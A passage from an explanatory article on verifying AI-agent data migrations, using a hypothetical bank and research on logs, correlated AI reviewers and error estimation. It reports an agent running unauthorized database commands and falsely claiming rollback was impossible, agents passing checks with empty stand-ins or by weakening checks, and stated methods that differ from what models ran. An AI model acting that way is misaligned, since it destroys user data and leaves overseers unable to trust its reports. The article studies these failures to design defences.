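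When Lemkin questioned the agent, it truthfully admitted running unauthorized commands. It also told him, wrongly, that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Only an outside check could distinguish the true statement from the false one. A log of database commands would confirm the deletion, and a trial restore would show whether recovery was possible.

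The agent's explanation that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing deserves the same caution. The model produced that explanation after the event, and it doesn't establish why the model issued the command. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account. Replit responded mostly by changing what the agent could do. It separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

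Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. In a migration, an agent might fail to open one branch's file, convert the rest and report that it had finished. A log kept by the file system would still show the failed attempt.

### Explanations that don't match the query

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, measured how often a model's stated method matches what it runs. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 questions that required database queries. In one version of the test, the model wrote a short summary of the operations it intended before writing the query. Of the 100 queries, 83 ran, but a checking program found the answer, summary and query consistent in only 67 cases. An inconsistent summary might say that the query excludes trial accounts when the query includes them.

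The summaries came before the queries, so the mismatches are plans that the model didn't follow. Explanations written afterwards could be more or less accurate. An auditor who read only these summaries would have an inaccurate picture of the queries that ran.

Dutta and Moharir also tried replacing the summary with an "execution contract", a structured list of the tables, filters, groupings and calculations that the query should use. A program can compare this list with the query. With contracts, 82 queries ran and the consistency figure was also 82, although the checker still found some queries that departed from their contracts in other ways.

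The study also shows that a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct method. Across the three versions of the test, the model gave 66 correct answers, but 35 of them came from queries that failed the checker's comparison with a reference query. A query with a missing filter can return the right total today and the wrong one after the data change. The bank's faulty rule also converts 03/03/1961 correctly, so a reviewer who saw only dates like that one would approve it.

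The count of 35 wrong queries is probably too high, because the checker sometimes rejects a valid query written in an unfamiliar way. The study tested one small model in a deliberately simple set-up, and the model scored well below specialised systems. The study is better evidence that explanations and queries can differ than of how often they do.

Dutta and Moharir's definition of trace integrity requires that someone be able to rerun the recorded operations on the same data and get the same result. An agent's summary can't meet that requirement, but a saved query can if the bank also keeps the version of the data it ran on.

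### Checking each step as it runs

A system that records every operation can also check each one before an error spreads. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) built RADAR, described in *Fail Loudly*, to run an AI agent's data analysis with such checks. The language model interprets the question, chooses the data and decides how to combine them. Ordinary program code then compares each proposed operation with what the system has recorded about the data.

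RADAR requires the agent to submit each step as one of eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. Each type has named inputs and arguments, and RADAR records the result. Suppose the agent submits a query for rows in which the country is "United States". If RADAR has a complete list of the column's values, and the only values are "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the query and returns the list to the agent. If RADAR has only a preview of the column, it lets the query run, because the value might appear further down. RADAR therefore has to record how much of the data it has examined as well as what it found.

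In another case, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. An earlier system joined the tables without specifying which rows matched and produced a normal-looking table of 25 rows. RADAR rejected the same kind of join, and the agent then matched the entries by rank.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly reviews its own plans, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, using the same language model for both. RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. It also left fewer tasks with no result (24, compared with 84), so it didn't reduce silent errors by giving up more often. Without its checks and the associated feedback and repairs, RADAR made 377 silent errors.

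Removing the stage that searches the source files and records the source of each piece of evidence had a larger effect, raising the count to 409. That doesn't show how much the records matter, because the agent also lost the evidence itself.

Among tasks with a result, errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can easily recognise a join with no matching condition, but it usually can't detect that the agent has chosen the wrong table or misunderstood a column. The bank's day-first rule is a misunderstanding of this sort, and RADAR's checks would probably miss it.

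Even with RADAR, more than a quarter of the tasks ended in a silent error. These were difficult analytical questions, so the rate is weak evidence of how often silent errors occur in a routine migration. The count also excludes any silent errors in partly correct results, because it covers only runs that scored zero.

### Protecting the log

A log is poor evidence if the agent can rewrite it. The system that runs the operations should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

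A hash chain adds further protection. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find different data that give the same result. Each log entry is stored with a hash of itself and the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *entryᵢ*)

Changing or deleting an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the bank should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that the agent and the log's administrators can't alter. An auditor can then recompute the chain and compare the result with that copy.

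This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected, but it doesn't ensure that the entries are true. If a faulty program records the wrong source account, the chain preserves the mistake. The chain also doesn't reveal operations that the system never logged, so the auditor should compare the number of entries with the number of changes in the database.

### The cost of keeping records

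If the log has a 200-byte entry for each of the 20 fields in each of the bank's 10 million records, it takes up 40 gigabytes. A bank can afford to store that much, but writing 200 million entries slows the migration. The bank can reduce both the log's size and the delay by recording the details of each rule, model and run once and giving every entry a short reference to them.

Provenance can sometimes be reconstructed without a log. Cheney and colleagues distinguish an eager approach, which records provenance during the transformation, from a lazy one, which works it out later from the source, the output and the transformation. The lazy approach adds no work during the transformation, but it fails once the source data are gone.

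The bank could use the lazy approach for birth dates. If it keeps the old database and every version of the conversion program, it can rerun a conversion and see how the rule handled a given date. Rewritten notes need the eager approach, because a model may produce different wording the second time. The bank has to save the old note, the new note, the prompt version and the model version when the model rewrites each note.

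These logs contain personal data, so Dutta and Moharir recommend protecting them as carefully as the data they describe, by restricting access and limiting how long they are kept. However, these time limits can make changes impossible to reverse. If the bank deletes the old birth dates after a year and discovers fault B in the thirteenth month, it can still use the log to identify the affected customers but not to restore their correct birth dates.

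### Searching a log that nobody can read

A complete log of the bank's migration would have 200 million entries, 20 for every customer record. Reading all of it would be harder than reading the data, but people can instead search it by rule or look for unusual patterns.

For example, the bank could count how often the birth-date rule switched from a day-first to a month-first reading at each branch. Branches that put the day first would have hardly any switches, while the closed branches would have about 5,000 if birthdays are spread evenly through the year. Those 5,000 dates are all correct, but they show that the closed branches wrote the month first, so the rule misread their ambiguous dates. This way, the bank can find fault B before any customer complains.

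Later edits can also help reveal faulty rules. If staff have changed 30 birth dates since the migration and 25 of them came from closed branches, the rule is worth checking. An auditor can also list the rules that applied to very few records, since developers are less likely to have tested them, or use the rule names to sample each rule's records separately.

These searches depend on logging decisions made before the migration. If the program had logged only "birth date converted", there would be no count of switches, although the bank could recreate it by rerunning the program on the old data. The searches also depend on errors leaving a pattern in the log. The 200 altered notes in fault A have the same prompt, model and type of entry as the correct ones, so searching by those fields can't separate them. Their log entries contain the old and new text, but finding the changed digits still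 requires comparing the numbers in the two versions.

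## When the checker makes the same mistakes as the worker

An AI reviewer can compare every old note with its new version, which no team of people could do. It can also look for changes in meaning that no invariant covers, such as a lost "not". But if it approves all 10 million records, the bank still needs to know how likely the reviewer was to catch the first model's errors. That depends largely on whether the two models make mistakes on the same records.

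### Independent errors

Two events are independent if one happening doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose one model reads the bank's dates, a second model checks them, and each misreads 1%. If their errors are independent, both misread the same date in about 1,000 of the 10 million records. If they always misread the same dates, the number is 100,000.

If both models are wrong but give different answers, the bank can still spot the problem. An error goes undetected when the checker accepts the worker's wrong answer. When errors are rare, the checker's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how often this happens.

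### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. If each of *N* versions fails on a share *p* of inputs, and the failures are independent, they all fail on the same input for a share *p*^*N* of inputs. The high cost of writing extra versions mostly confined the idea to safety-critical systems, but cheap AI-written code has revived interest in it.

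*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests, and the tests differed between programs so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, thoroughly tested program.

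Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

To test whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson calculated

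*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

where *K* is the number of inputs with several failures, *n* is the number of inputs and *P* is the probability of several failures under independence. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. The result was 100.51.

In one strongly dependent pair, a program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

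About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. These shared faults came from similar misunderstandings. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one programmer checked for an angle of 0 degrees at one of the points but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that compilers and tests may remove individual slips but leave the misconceptions that people share. If so, most of the errors left in a migration that has passed many automatic checks may be ones that a second reader would also make.

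The extra versions were still useful. Exactly one program failed on each of roughly 15,200 other inputs, so comparing its output with any other program's would have exposed the failure. Knight and Leveson conclude that the method may work, but less well than it would if the programs failed independently. They tested only one problem, with programs of at most 1,004 lines.

### Shared errors among language models

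Language models learn from overlapping data, so they may share misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers that 71 models on one leaderboard gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

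Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing a checker from another company should therefore help, but two accurate models may still share many errors.

Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the reason for the agreement hardly matters to an auditor, since a wrong answer that both the worker and the checker choose will pass. A larger gap in the evidence is that these percentages cover only questions both models got wrong, so they don't show how often a checker is wrong when the worker is.

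Kim and colleagues also used one model, the judge, to grade others by treating its answers as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. A bank that uses a cheap model to check a stronger one should therefore expect false alarms as well as missed errors.

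Asking the same model repeatedly adds surprisingly little. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven fairly small open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times for each answer. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The effective number of verdicts is

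*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of verdicts and *ρ* is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item. With the reference answer in the prompt, the least repetitive model had a *ρ* of about 0.5. By this formula, asking it 20 times instead of ten would raise the effective number from 1.81 to only 1.89, and no number of repetitions would raise it to 2. Repetition averages out random variation, but a model that misunderstands a record usually misunderstands it every time.

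### What AI reviewers catch

DELEGATE-52, the benchmark of long editing tasks, gives one measure of how well an AI judge detects damage. Laban and colleagues compared their field-specific scoring programs with several general measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 as a judge. The general measures explained at most 25% of the variance in the programs' scores, a correlation of about 0.5. An auditor who ranked documents by such a score would often place badly damaged ones among the good ones. But the judge rated similarity, and a reviewer that looks for particular errors may do better.

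BenchGuard, a system that looks for faults in AI benchmarks, gives its reviewers a more specific task. A model compares a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software settings, and reports contradictions (Tu, Wang and colleagues, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, 2026). In one case, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. To measure how much such reviews miss, Tu and colleagues used 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had separately reviewed. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues.

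The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly identified 13 of the 24 issues, and four other models identified between 8 and 12 each. Together the five found 20. If they had missed issues independently, they would have missed about one between them instead of four. With so few issues, the gap could be partly chance, but it is what we would expect if models tend to miss the same issues. Adding the other four models was still worthwhile, especially as the whole review cost less than $15.

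The expert review also missed a problem that all five models flagged. One reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. Tu and colleagues suggest that the solution's author knew why the samples had to be removed and didn't notice that the instructions left it out.

A checker can also redo the work instead of reading it. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) does this to find wrong answers in benchmarks where models turn questions into database queries. Four models each write their own query, and the system compares the results with those of the official answer. It also examines the structure of the queries and estimates which models to trust on which kinds of query.

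On 298 tasks that people had checked by hand, SALUS flagged 154 of the 166 wrong official answers and 15 of the 132 correct ones. A simple majority vote of the same four models caught 153 wrong answers but also flagged 25 correct ones, so SALUS's more elaborate method mainly reduced false alarms. The table shows which errors SALUS caught.

| What was wrong with the task | Errors | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
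| The official query | 134 | 127 |
| The question was ambiguous | 14 | 14 |
| The question relied on a false assumption about the data | 8 | 6 |
| Tables in the database contradicted each other | 7 | 4 |
| The hint supplied with the question | 3 | 3 |

SALUS works best when the models disagree with the official answer. An ambiguous question tends to produce different readings, which draws attention to it. When all the models use the same flawed data, they may all reproduce the official answer, and nothing looks wrong. The smaller categories have too few cases to give reliable rates, but this explanation for the misses is plausible.

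Zhou and colleagues illustrate the value of agreement by assuming that each of four models is right 65% of the time and that their errors are independent. The chance that all four are wrong and agree is then at most 0.35^4, or 1.5%. For fault B, that chance could be close to 100%, because four models given 03/04/1961 without being told that the branch wrote the month first may all read it as 3 April. Giving one model the branch's original paperwork would be more useful than adding more models, which would make the bank more confident in the wrong date.

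### The reviewers in the Bun port

When agents ported Bun from Zig to Rust, at least two AI reviewers checked each change. Sumner explains that the reviewers worked in separate contexts, so they saw the changed code but not the author's reasoning. Their instructions were to assume the code was wrong and find out why. This setup stops an author's mistaken argument from persuading the reviewer, but it does not remove misconceptions that come from training, because the authors and reviewers were all copies of Claude.

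A reviewer caught one bug in code that closes a pipe, a channel that carries data between programs. The closing operation finishes some time after the program requests it, and it needs the pipe's memory until then. The new Rust code released that memory immediately, so the operation would have used memory that no longer belonged to the pipe and then tried to release it a second time. The code compiled and looked reasonable. The fix kept the memory in place until the pipe had closed.

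Sumner describes three such bugs and says reviewers caught many more, but doesn't report how many they caught or missed. Since two reviewers checked every line, the port's 19 known regressions presumably all got past them. The reviewers' catch rate for known bugs would be 99% if they caught 1,900 others but only 50% if they caught 19, and undiscovered bugs would lower either figure.

### False alarms when errors are rare

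Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of the bank's 3,240 wrong records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the correct ones. It would flag about 2,600 wrong records and 10,000 correct ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most about one correct record in 3,900.

This reviewer would still be very useful. People could read all the flagged records in about 420 hours. In the same time they could read about 12,600 randomly chosen records, which would contain only about four errors. People should also be better at recognising errors among the flagged records, because errors are much more common there.

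False alarms are a bigger problem at the rates researchers have measured on harder tasks. SALUS flagged 11% of correct answers. A reviewer with that rate would flag about 1.1 million correct bank records, which would take people about 38,000 hours to read.

A second reviewer can reduce either missed errors or false alarms, depending on how the bank combines the two verdicts. The figures in the table hold if both reviewers have 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false alarm rate, and make mistakes independently.

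| Records that people read | Real errors | Correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a single reviewer | 2,592 | 9,997 |
| Flagged by either of two reviewers | 3,110 | 19,984 |
| Flagged by both reviewers | 2,074 | 10 |

If the two reviewers always made the same mistakes, all three rows would be identical, and the second reviewer would add only cost. Real pairs of models probably fall in between. The bank can find out where by having both models review a sample of records that people have already checked carefully.

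An average sensitivity of 80% can also hide a complete failure on one kind of error. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of faults A and C but reads the closed branches' dates day-first, as the conversion program did. It then flags only 192 real errors, along with the same 10,000 correct records, so fewer than 2% of its flags are real. Even if people correct every error it flags, 3,048 of the 3,240 errors remain. The statistical corrections for a judge's errors don't solve this if the people who label the sample make the same mistake.

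### Agents that can see the check

Errors can also depend on the check, because an agent that can see it may produce something that passes without doing the task. The empty stand-ins in the Bun port got past the compiler this way. Sumner doesn't say how many of them the agents had written. The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, until he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

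An agent that can edit a check may weaken it for an apparently good reason. Suppose the program that compares numbers in the bank's notes keeps raising false alarms because the model has rounded amounts such as 449.99 to 450. The agent adds a rule to ignore differences under 10%. The false alarms disappear, but so does the warning about a repayment that changed from 450 to 480. The report still shows that the program compared all 10 million notes, and it now shows no errors.

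Even if the agent doesn't change the check, passing it is weak evidence once the agent has used it to guide repairs, because any errors that remain are ones the check misses. The same applies to an AI reviewer if the agent keeps rewriting a note until the reviewer approves it. Some rewrites will correct the note, while others may only make the error harder to notice.

One remedy is to hide some checks from the agent. The bank could show the agent the comparison of numbers in notes but hold back the comparison of birth dates with identity numbers until the end. If the hidden check fails and the agent uses the results to repair its work, that check is no longer hidden, so the auditor needs others in reserve. Hiding a check also doesn't make it independent. A hidden check written by someone who assumes every branch put the day first would still miss fault B.

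Tests should be read-only for the agent, and the auditor should run them from a separate copy. This prevents the agent from loosening a comparison or deleting a test that its work fails. The agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, which only new inputs would expose.

The auditor should draw the sample for human review after the work is final. If the agent knows in advance which 3,000 records people will read, it can process those more carefully, and a clean sample then puts no upper bound on the errors in the rest. The bank can prevent this by saving a cryptographic hash of the finished database, then choosing the records at random, and confirming that the hash still matches when the review begins.

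## Estimating what all the checks missed

The bank can estimate how many errors got past all its checks by planting errors and counting how many the checks catch, by comparing what separate checkers found, or by counting the kinds of defect that turned up only once.

### Planting errors

A seeded error is one that an auditor plants on purpose. If the checks catch a share *s* of the planted errors and also find *r* real ones, the estimate is:

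real errors remaining = *r*(1 − *s*) / *s*

Suppose the bank is worried about notes whose meaning has changed, such as the one that lost its "not". It plants 500 changes of this kind in a copy of the notes and runs its AI reviewer on the copy. The reviewer catches 400 (80%), and people confirm 240 real errors among its other flags. The estimated total is 240/0.8 = 300 real errors, so about 60 remain. From chance alone, the number remaining could be anywhere from about 40 to 80.

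Programmers call a similar technique mutation testing. A tool makes a small change to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. In *FlyCatcher* (2026), tests that ran the altered code missed 1,822 of 3,366 mutants of Java programs. In the C-to-Rust study, the share of planted bugs that Hassnain caught ranged from 20% to 91%.

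The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the bank's reviewer catches 80% of the planted changes but only 60% of the real errors, the 240 real errors it caught are 60% of 400, and 160 remain. The assumption has some support for ordinary software. Ahmed (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cites several studies in which mutants were closely linked to real bugs, but notes that nobody had systematically tested this for faults in deep learning programs. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) cautions that a mutant can be useful for testing without resembling the faults left in software that people use.

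Errors written by AI seem to be harder to catch than planted ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review hardware designs, including 42 that had one version with a real bug written by a language model and another with a planted bug. In 504 reviews of each version, the models missed the real bug 28 times and the planted bug 9 times. Using the planted bugs to estimate how many real ones were missed would therefore have given about nine, roughly a third of the true number. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code generated to look right.

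A smaller comparison also found that AI reviewers caught planted defects more often than real ones. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) tested four AI review methods on 47 software design documents with planted defects. The methods caught 79–88% of the planted defects that a reader could spot from the document alone. On 11 other documents, each with a real defect that its developers had later corrected, the same methods each caught only three to five of these defects. Eleven cases are too few for a precise rate, and the real defects may have been of different kinds from the planted ones.

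The mix of planted errors also affects the estimate. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) tested a general AI reviewer on 27 planted defects. The reviewer caught 11 overall, including five of the six in the naming of reporting guidelines but only one of the nine in style. A different mix could have produced a very different total, so an auditor should calculate a separate estimate for each kind of error. Rule-based checks caught all 27, but the test didn't measure how well they catch kinds of defect that nobody planted.

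Two mistakes in scoring can distort *s*. Some planted changes are harmless, and a checker that correctly ignores them appears to have missed an error. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly faulty designs were sound and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers seemed to miss. A checker can also flag a faulty item for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. An auditor should count a planted error as caught only if the checker identifies that specific error.

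An auditor can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. Suppose the bank swaps the day and month in 500 birth dates from ordinary branches, which write the day first. Reviewers who compare these dates with the old records catch all 500, so their measured sensitivity is 100%. But they miss every wrong date in fault B, because they also read the closed branches' dates as day-first.

### Comparing what two checkers found

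Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, putting them back, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. An auditor can do the same with two checkers. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors, with *m* in common, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one checker finds 120 errors and another finds 100, including 60 that the first also found. The second checker caught 60 of the first one's 120 errors, so its sensitivity is about 50%, and the 100 errors it found imply a total of about 200. Together the checkers found 160 different errors, which leaves about 40 unseen. This method, called capture-recapture, needs no planted errors. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections.

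The formula assumes that the checkers find errors independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. When some are easy for both checkers and others are hard for both, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 easy errors, which each checker catches 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Each checker finds about 100 errors, with 82 in common. The formula estimates a total of 122 errors, which would leave only four unseen, but 82 are actually unseen.

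Farrag's experiment shows almost exactly this failure. Its documents lacked 141 decisions that the designers had supposedly agreed on. Three reviews by a single AI reviewer found 98 of these omissions in total, and a Google plugin that runs the same model through five stages of review found 76. The two methods had 67 findings in common, so the formula implies that they missed four omissions, but they actually missed 34. According to *Context Engineering*, capture-recapture predicts that two or three structured passes find nearly all defects, but Farrag's figures show that a large overlap can give that impression when many defects remain.

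With more than two checkers, or repeated runs of one, auditors can use Chao's estimator, which estimates the number of unseen errors as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of errors found exactly once and *f*₂ the number found exactly twice. If 40 errors were found once and 20 were found twice, the estimate is 40 unseen errors. The estimator allows for some errors being harder to find than others, but its result is best read as a minimum.

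*The History Is the Detector* (2026) applied a version of this estimator to ten identical AI security scans of an old copy of Pillow, a software library for images. The scans reported 243 suspicious places in the code, and the estimated total was about 302, suggesting that the scans had found 80% of what was there. But the copy contained 21 known vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed, and the ten scans found only four of them. Most of the others were in code that the tool never gave the model to examine. The estimate of 302 is therefore for what this tool could report if someone kept running it, not for the number of flaws in Pillow.

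Even that narrower total may keep rising as checks are repeated. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times to look for bugs in 20 open-source projects. The first five runs produced 5,689 different findings, and the next five raised the total to 7,472. A model that treats all findings as equally likely to appear fitted the data very badly; it implied that only about 100 were left after the tenth run. The best-fitting model has a stable core of findings that appear in most runs and an endless supply of rare ones. Since a fixed program has a finite number of bugs, an endless supply would have to consist increasingly of false alarms, so people need to confirm findings before using them in the formula.

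If an agent does the calculation, someone should check it. In one task in *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent was supposed to use capture-recapture to estimate the number of unique documents in several collections. The agent named that method in its report but had only scaled up a small sample, and its estimate was far off.

### Kinds of defect seen only once

A third approach estimates how likely the next input is to reveal something new, and leaves open how many errors exist. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. The Good-Turing estimate is:

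chance that the next input shows something new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of inputs. Suppose the bank sends a million randomly chosen past requests to its old and new software and sorts the differences by cause. If three causes appear exactly once, the chance that the next request reveals a new cause is about three in a million. The reasoning is that when many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet.

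*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer may run for days without a crash, so Böhme counts the different paths that inputs take through the program. The chance of finding a new path is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new crash, if any undiscovered crash lies on an unexplored path. In one example, the estimate fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day.

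A silent error can occur on a path that has already run many times. The bank's program handles 03/04/1961 the same way whether it comes from an ordinary branch, where the result is right, or a closed branch, where it is wrong. If we counted paths, we would conclude that there was almost nothing left to find, even though all 3,000 wrong dates remained.

The estimate also depends on how the auditor counts kinds. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) criticises the plain estimate for treating pieces of code as independent. One unusual input can run dozens of pieces for the first time, and each then counts as a separate kind seen once. This makes the estimate too high, so testers may continue longer than necessary. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the same estimate to judge how much new material further sampling from language models would produce, and notes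 that paraphrases have a similar effect. If an AI reviewer describes the same error in two ways and the auditor counts both, the estimate rises.

For very rare errors, the estimate is also far less certain than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability 1 − *γ*, the estimate from *n* independent inputs is wrong by no more than:

1/*n* + 2.42√(ln(4/*γ*)/*n*)

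For a million inputs and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.5 percentage points. The bank's estimate was 0.0003%, so the guarantee establishes only that the true chance is below about 0.5%. The estimate's real error is probably much smaller, but the bank can't prove it this way. The inputs must also be independent and resemble future use. Many fuzzers violate independence by choosing new inputs based on the results of earlier ones.

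### Combining several checks

Suppose three checks miss 20%, 30% and 40% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4%. But if a tenth of all errors are invisible to every check, at least 10% get through. When a share *u* is invisible to all of them and the checks are independent on the rest, the escape rate is:

*u* + (1 − *u*) × the product of (*mᵢ* − *u*)/(1 − *u*)

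where *mᵢ* is the share that check *i* misses overall. In this example it comes to 10.7%. A fourth check with the same blind spot could remove at most the last 0.7 points.

*The History Is the Detector* compared five AI scanning set-ups on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, using 64 flaws that the developers later disclosed. Two set-ups used the same scanner with different models, and 29 flaws escaped both. The other three missed 42, 49 and 61. If these misses had been independent, about 14 flaws would have escaped every scanner, but 21 did, including four in files that none of the scanners could read. Models can also share misconceptions, as the evidence on AI reviewers showed.

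Adding a check that has different information can catch many more errors than repeating the same check. Farrag looked at 140 cases in which an AI reviewer that saw only the design document had missed an omission twice. A third review of the same kind caught the omission in 11 cases, while a reviewer that had also read the conversation behind the design caught it in 121.

### Every method against the same faults

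The table lists the bank's checks. For the samples, the percentages are the chance of finding at least one wrong record, assuming the reader recognises it as wrong. For the AI reviewer, they are the chance of catching any particular wrong record.

| Method | Fault A: altered notes | Fault B: wrong birth dates | Fault C: swapped balances | Note that lost its "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random records | By chance (6%) | By chance (59%) | By chance (1%) | By chance (0.03%) |
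| 3,000 records, partly from closed branches and large accounts | By chance (5%) | By chance (95%) | By chance (95%, if the accounts are large) | By chance (0.03%) |
| Record counts, totals and valid formats | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Old and new balance of each account | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Numbers in old and new notes | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Birth dates against identity numbers | Missed | Caught where the number contains the date | Missed | Missed |
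| Round trip of dates with the same wrong rule | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Second date converter with the same wrong rule | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Second date converter based on the branches' paperwork | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The old system's tests | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Search of the provenance log | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| AI reviewer that reads all dates day-first | By chance (80%) | Missed | By chance (80%) | By chance (80%) |

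One quick comparison can detect fault A and another can detect fault C, but detecting fault B requires a method that uses a source other than the faulty rule. Seven methods miss fault B, so a bank could run all of them and still have 3,000 wrong dates.

Only the AI reviewer has a good chance of catching the lost "not". If the estimate from the planted changes is right, about 60 notes with a changed meaning remain after the AI review. There may also be faults that fit none of the table's columns. We could fill in the table because we invented the faults, but a real bank has to choose its checks before it knows what went wrong.

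### Deciding whether to accept the remainder

The bank can't correct every error, so it has to decide what it can tolerate, preferably before it sees the results. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes something similar for security certificates, with fixed thresholds for the remaining risk and a clear statement of the conditions under which the guarantee holds.

Since some errors do far more damage than others, expected harm is a better threshold than a count:

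expected harm = errors remaining × chance that each causes harm × average cost of the harm

Suppose one changed note in 20 leads to a bad decision that costs 1,000. The 60 remaining notes then have an expected cost of 3,000, or 8,000 if 160 remain. If the checks had missed the 40 swapped balances instead, and each cost 1,000 to correct, the total would be 40,000. The bank should repeat the calculation with a pessimistic number of errors, because the estimates are too low when the checks share blind spots or the planted errors are too easy to find.

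An average can also hide a few errors that the bank should never accept. A lost "not" in a note about sharing data could expose a customer's private information. If a search finds 20,000 notes that mention consent, people can read all of them in about 670 hours, which is a much better use of their time than reading random notes for just as long.

#### Staged release

The bank can limit the damage from unknown faults by moving a small share of customers first. If it chooses 1% of them at random, and the checks had missed fault B, that group would include about 30 of the fault's wrong dates. It would have only a 33% chance of including any of the 40 swapped balances. A staged release therefore gives early warning of common faults but little warning of rare ones. If the bank instead starts with its newest branch, the first stage will contain no records from the closed branches and can't reveal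 faults specific to them.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good-Turing estimate to this decision. If 10,000 customers have used the new system, and six defects have each affected exactly one of them, the chance that the next customer meets a new defect is about six in 10,000. This estimate gives more weight to a fault on the sign-in page than to one in an obscure menu, whereas a count of remaining defects would treat them equally. The bank has to record how many customers met each defect, because a list with one entry per defect would make every defect look as if it had affected only one customer.

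The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true average was 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples. With 100 reports, it was too low in 11%. The bank should therefore leave a margin, especially after a short first stage. The method also counts only defects that somebody notices. A customer will probably spot a wrong balance within days, but may not see a wrong birth date until a pension offer arrives years later.

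#### Late discoveries

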